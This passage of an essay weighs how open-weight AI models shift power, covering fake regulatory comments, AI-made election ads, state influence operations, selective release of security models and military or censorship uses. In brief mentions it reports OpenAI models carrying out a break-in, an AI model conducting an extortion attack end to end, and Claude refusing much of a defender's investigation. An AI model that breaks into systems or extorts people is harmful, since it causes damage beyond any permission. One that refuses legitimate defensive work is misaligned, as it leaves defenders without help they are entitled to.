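The appeal rules matter too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, unlike with the other two kinds of insurance in the table. Federal inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers more careful and may help explain why more appeals succeed. Automatic review helps people who have no agent and would never have asked for a review.

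### Comments to regulators

Many governments invite comments before they change a rule, and software was producing fake ones well before ChatGPT. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on a plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them. A 19-year-old student with a computer had almost matched that, submitting 7.7 million for the other side, but the regulator still repealed the rules.

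AI makes fake public comments harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, used GPT-2, an early open model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health coverage for poor people. His comments made up more than half of those submitted. People who later saw a sample could not reliably tell them from real ones. Weiss used an ordinary laptop and told officials what he had done. The open model greatly increased what one student could do, but it would have done the same for a lobbying firm.

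Organized interests have since used AI in real campaigns. In June 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected rules meant to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. When officials contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the messages.

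The campaign's organizers clearly gained an easy way to look popular, though it is uncertain whether this won them the vote. The board voted 7 to 5, so the comments could have changed the result, but its members had also heard from businesses, mayors and residents worried about costs.

Regulators can make mass commenting less effective by verifying senders and grouping similar comments. American agencies are supposed to respond to important arguments rather than count votes, so one well-researched comment can matter more than 10,000 copies of another. Verification and grouping would protect a residents' group better than giving it enough computing power to send 10,000 comments of its own.

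### Campaigns and foreign influence

Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, political groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that year's US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

Both parties could use the same tools, so unequal access does not explain the 90%. Republican groups seem to have been more willing to use AI in this way. The $187 million was the cost of showing the ads. AI can make a video for a few dollars, but a candidate still has to pay a television station or social media company to show it. Cheaper production helps candidates who could not afford a film crew, but those with large advertising budgets keep their advantage.

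Nobody has shown how many votes the ads changed. Voters often could not tell that AI had been involved. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, Fortune reported.

Foreign governments' campaigns face a similar problem in reaching people. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation, The Record reported. The Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, with local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. They also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or recirculated nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social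 media seem to have attracted little attention.

The more successful parts of both operations relied on something besides AI, a staffed office in one case and editors willing to publish in the other. A state can pay for an office more easily than a small activist group can.

OpenAI could find these operations because they ran through its service. Operators who download a model avoid this detection. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, had moved from OpenAI's models to its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. This is one of the clearer cases in which open weights helped a state-backed group, since a Western company could no longer stop it by closing its accounts. Recorded Future found that the network had created at least 200 new websites in 2025, but that count doesn't show how many people read them.

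### When defenders need an open model

Open weights directly helped the defender in July 2026, when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model after Claude refused to do much of the investigation into the break-in by OpenAI models. Hugging Face could do this because the weights were already public and it had engineers who knew how to run them. A hospital in the same position would probably have had to hire someone, and might have lost days.

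A closed developer could avoid many such refusals by verifying security staff in advance. But the defender would then depend on having a verified account on the day of an attack, and in this case the attacking models came from another AI company.

Attackers have open tools too. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) cite two attacks from July 2026. One was the first documented extortion attack that an AI model carried out from start to finish, and the other used an open-source harness against Thailand's finance ministry. A small group can evidently use agents to threaten a large institution, which disperses power in a way that few supporters of open models want.

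Happe and colleagues think attackers will gain more than defenders in the short term because attacking takes few resources, while defenders have to protect everything. They say the same technology could, in the longer term, give many more people access to good security testing. The study also reviews AI companies' own misuse reports, which mostly describe criminals using AI to speed up familiar work. Those reports cover only activity the companies noticed, so they provide little evidence about people running open models.

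### Who gets the strongest security models first

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave access to large partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

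The choice made sense as a way to protect the most people quickly. If Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone, a billion users get the repair without access to Mythos. Giving the model to everyone at once would also have given it to criminals before the repairs were ready.

But this arrangement lets one company decide who counts as a defender. Software makers and large banks qualified, while a town council, a small security firm or a group protecting dissidents' phones had to wait for others to make repairs. Several partners are also competitors of firms that were left out, and a security company with early access can offer its customers a service that its rivals can't match.

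Including the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, helped fill one gap. As Heartbleed showed, a program that protects much of the web may have a single full-time developer, who may be a more important defender than a bank with 1,000 security staff. A fair system would choose people by how many others depend on their work and let anyone refused appeal to someone outside the company.

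The partners' advantage was also brief. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Happe and colleagues describe its abilities as comparable. Open models have trailed by roughly four to seven months at hacking, which gives selected defenders some time to make repairs but not enough to replace old equipment. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI again shared dangerous findings with a small group first, when they withheld details of the weaknesses in internet cryptography.

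### Police, censors and armies

Open weights increase a state's power only if the state could not have built or bought something similar. China's army is the best-documented user. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. Meta's license banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban in China. The army probably gained little from open weights, though, because Chinese companies were making strong models of their own by then.

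The army has since turned to those companies. In October 2025, Reuters found a dozen Chinese military procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Open weights make it easier for separate units to install DeepSeek's models on their own machines. But because DeepSeek is a Chinese company, the government could probably get access to its models even if DeepSeek had never published them.

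Censorship is harder to assess because outsiders often do not know which model a system uses. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples meant to help a language model identify politically sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. The leak did not show who built the system or whether its model was open. China had effective censorship long before language models, so they may mainly reduce the number of people needed to read posts.

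In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on code for a tool that monitored social media for calls to protest against China in Western countries. The operators said they sent the tool's reports to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The ban took away the operators' programming assistant, but the tool itself appeared to run on a Llama model, which nobody could withdraw from them.

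A democratic government may also want uses that a closed developer refuses. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Even if every closed developer had refused, the Pentagon could have adapted an open model, though a weaker one.

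Open weights probably matter most to governments that have no AI industry and that foreign suppliers refuse to serve. A police force in such a country could download a model and use it to sort informers' reports or search seized phones, and no company could cut off its access. Outsiders are also least likely to discover these uses, because AI companies have no customer records to examine when a model runs on a government's own machines.
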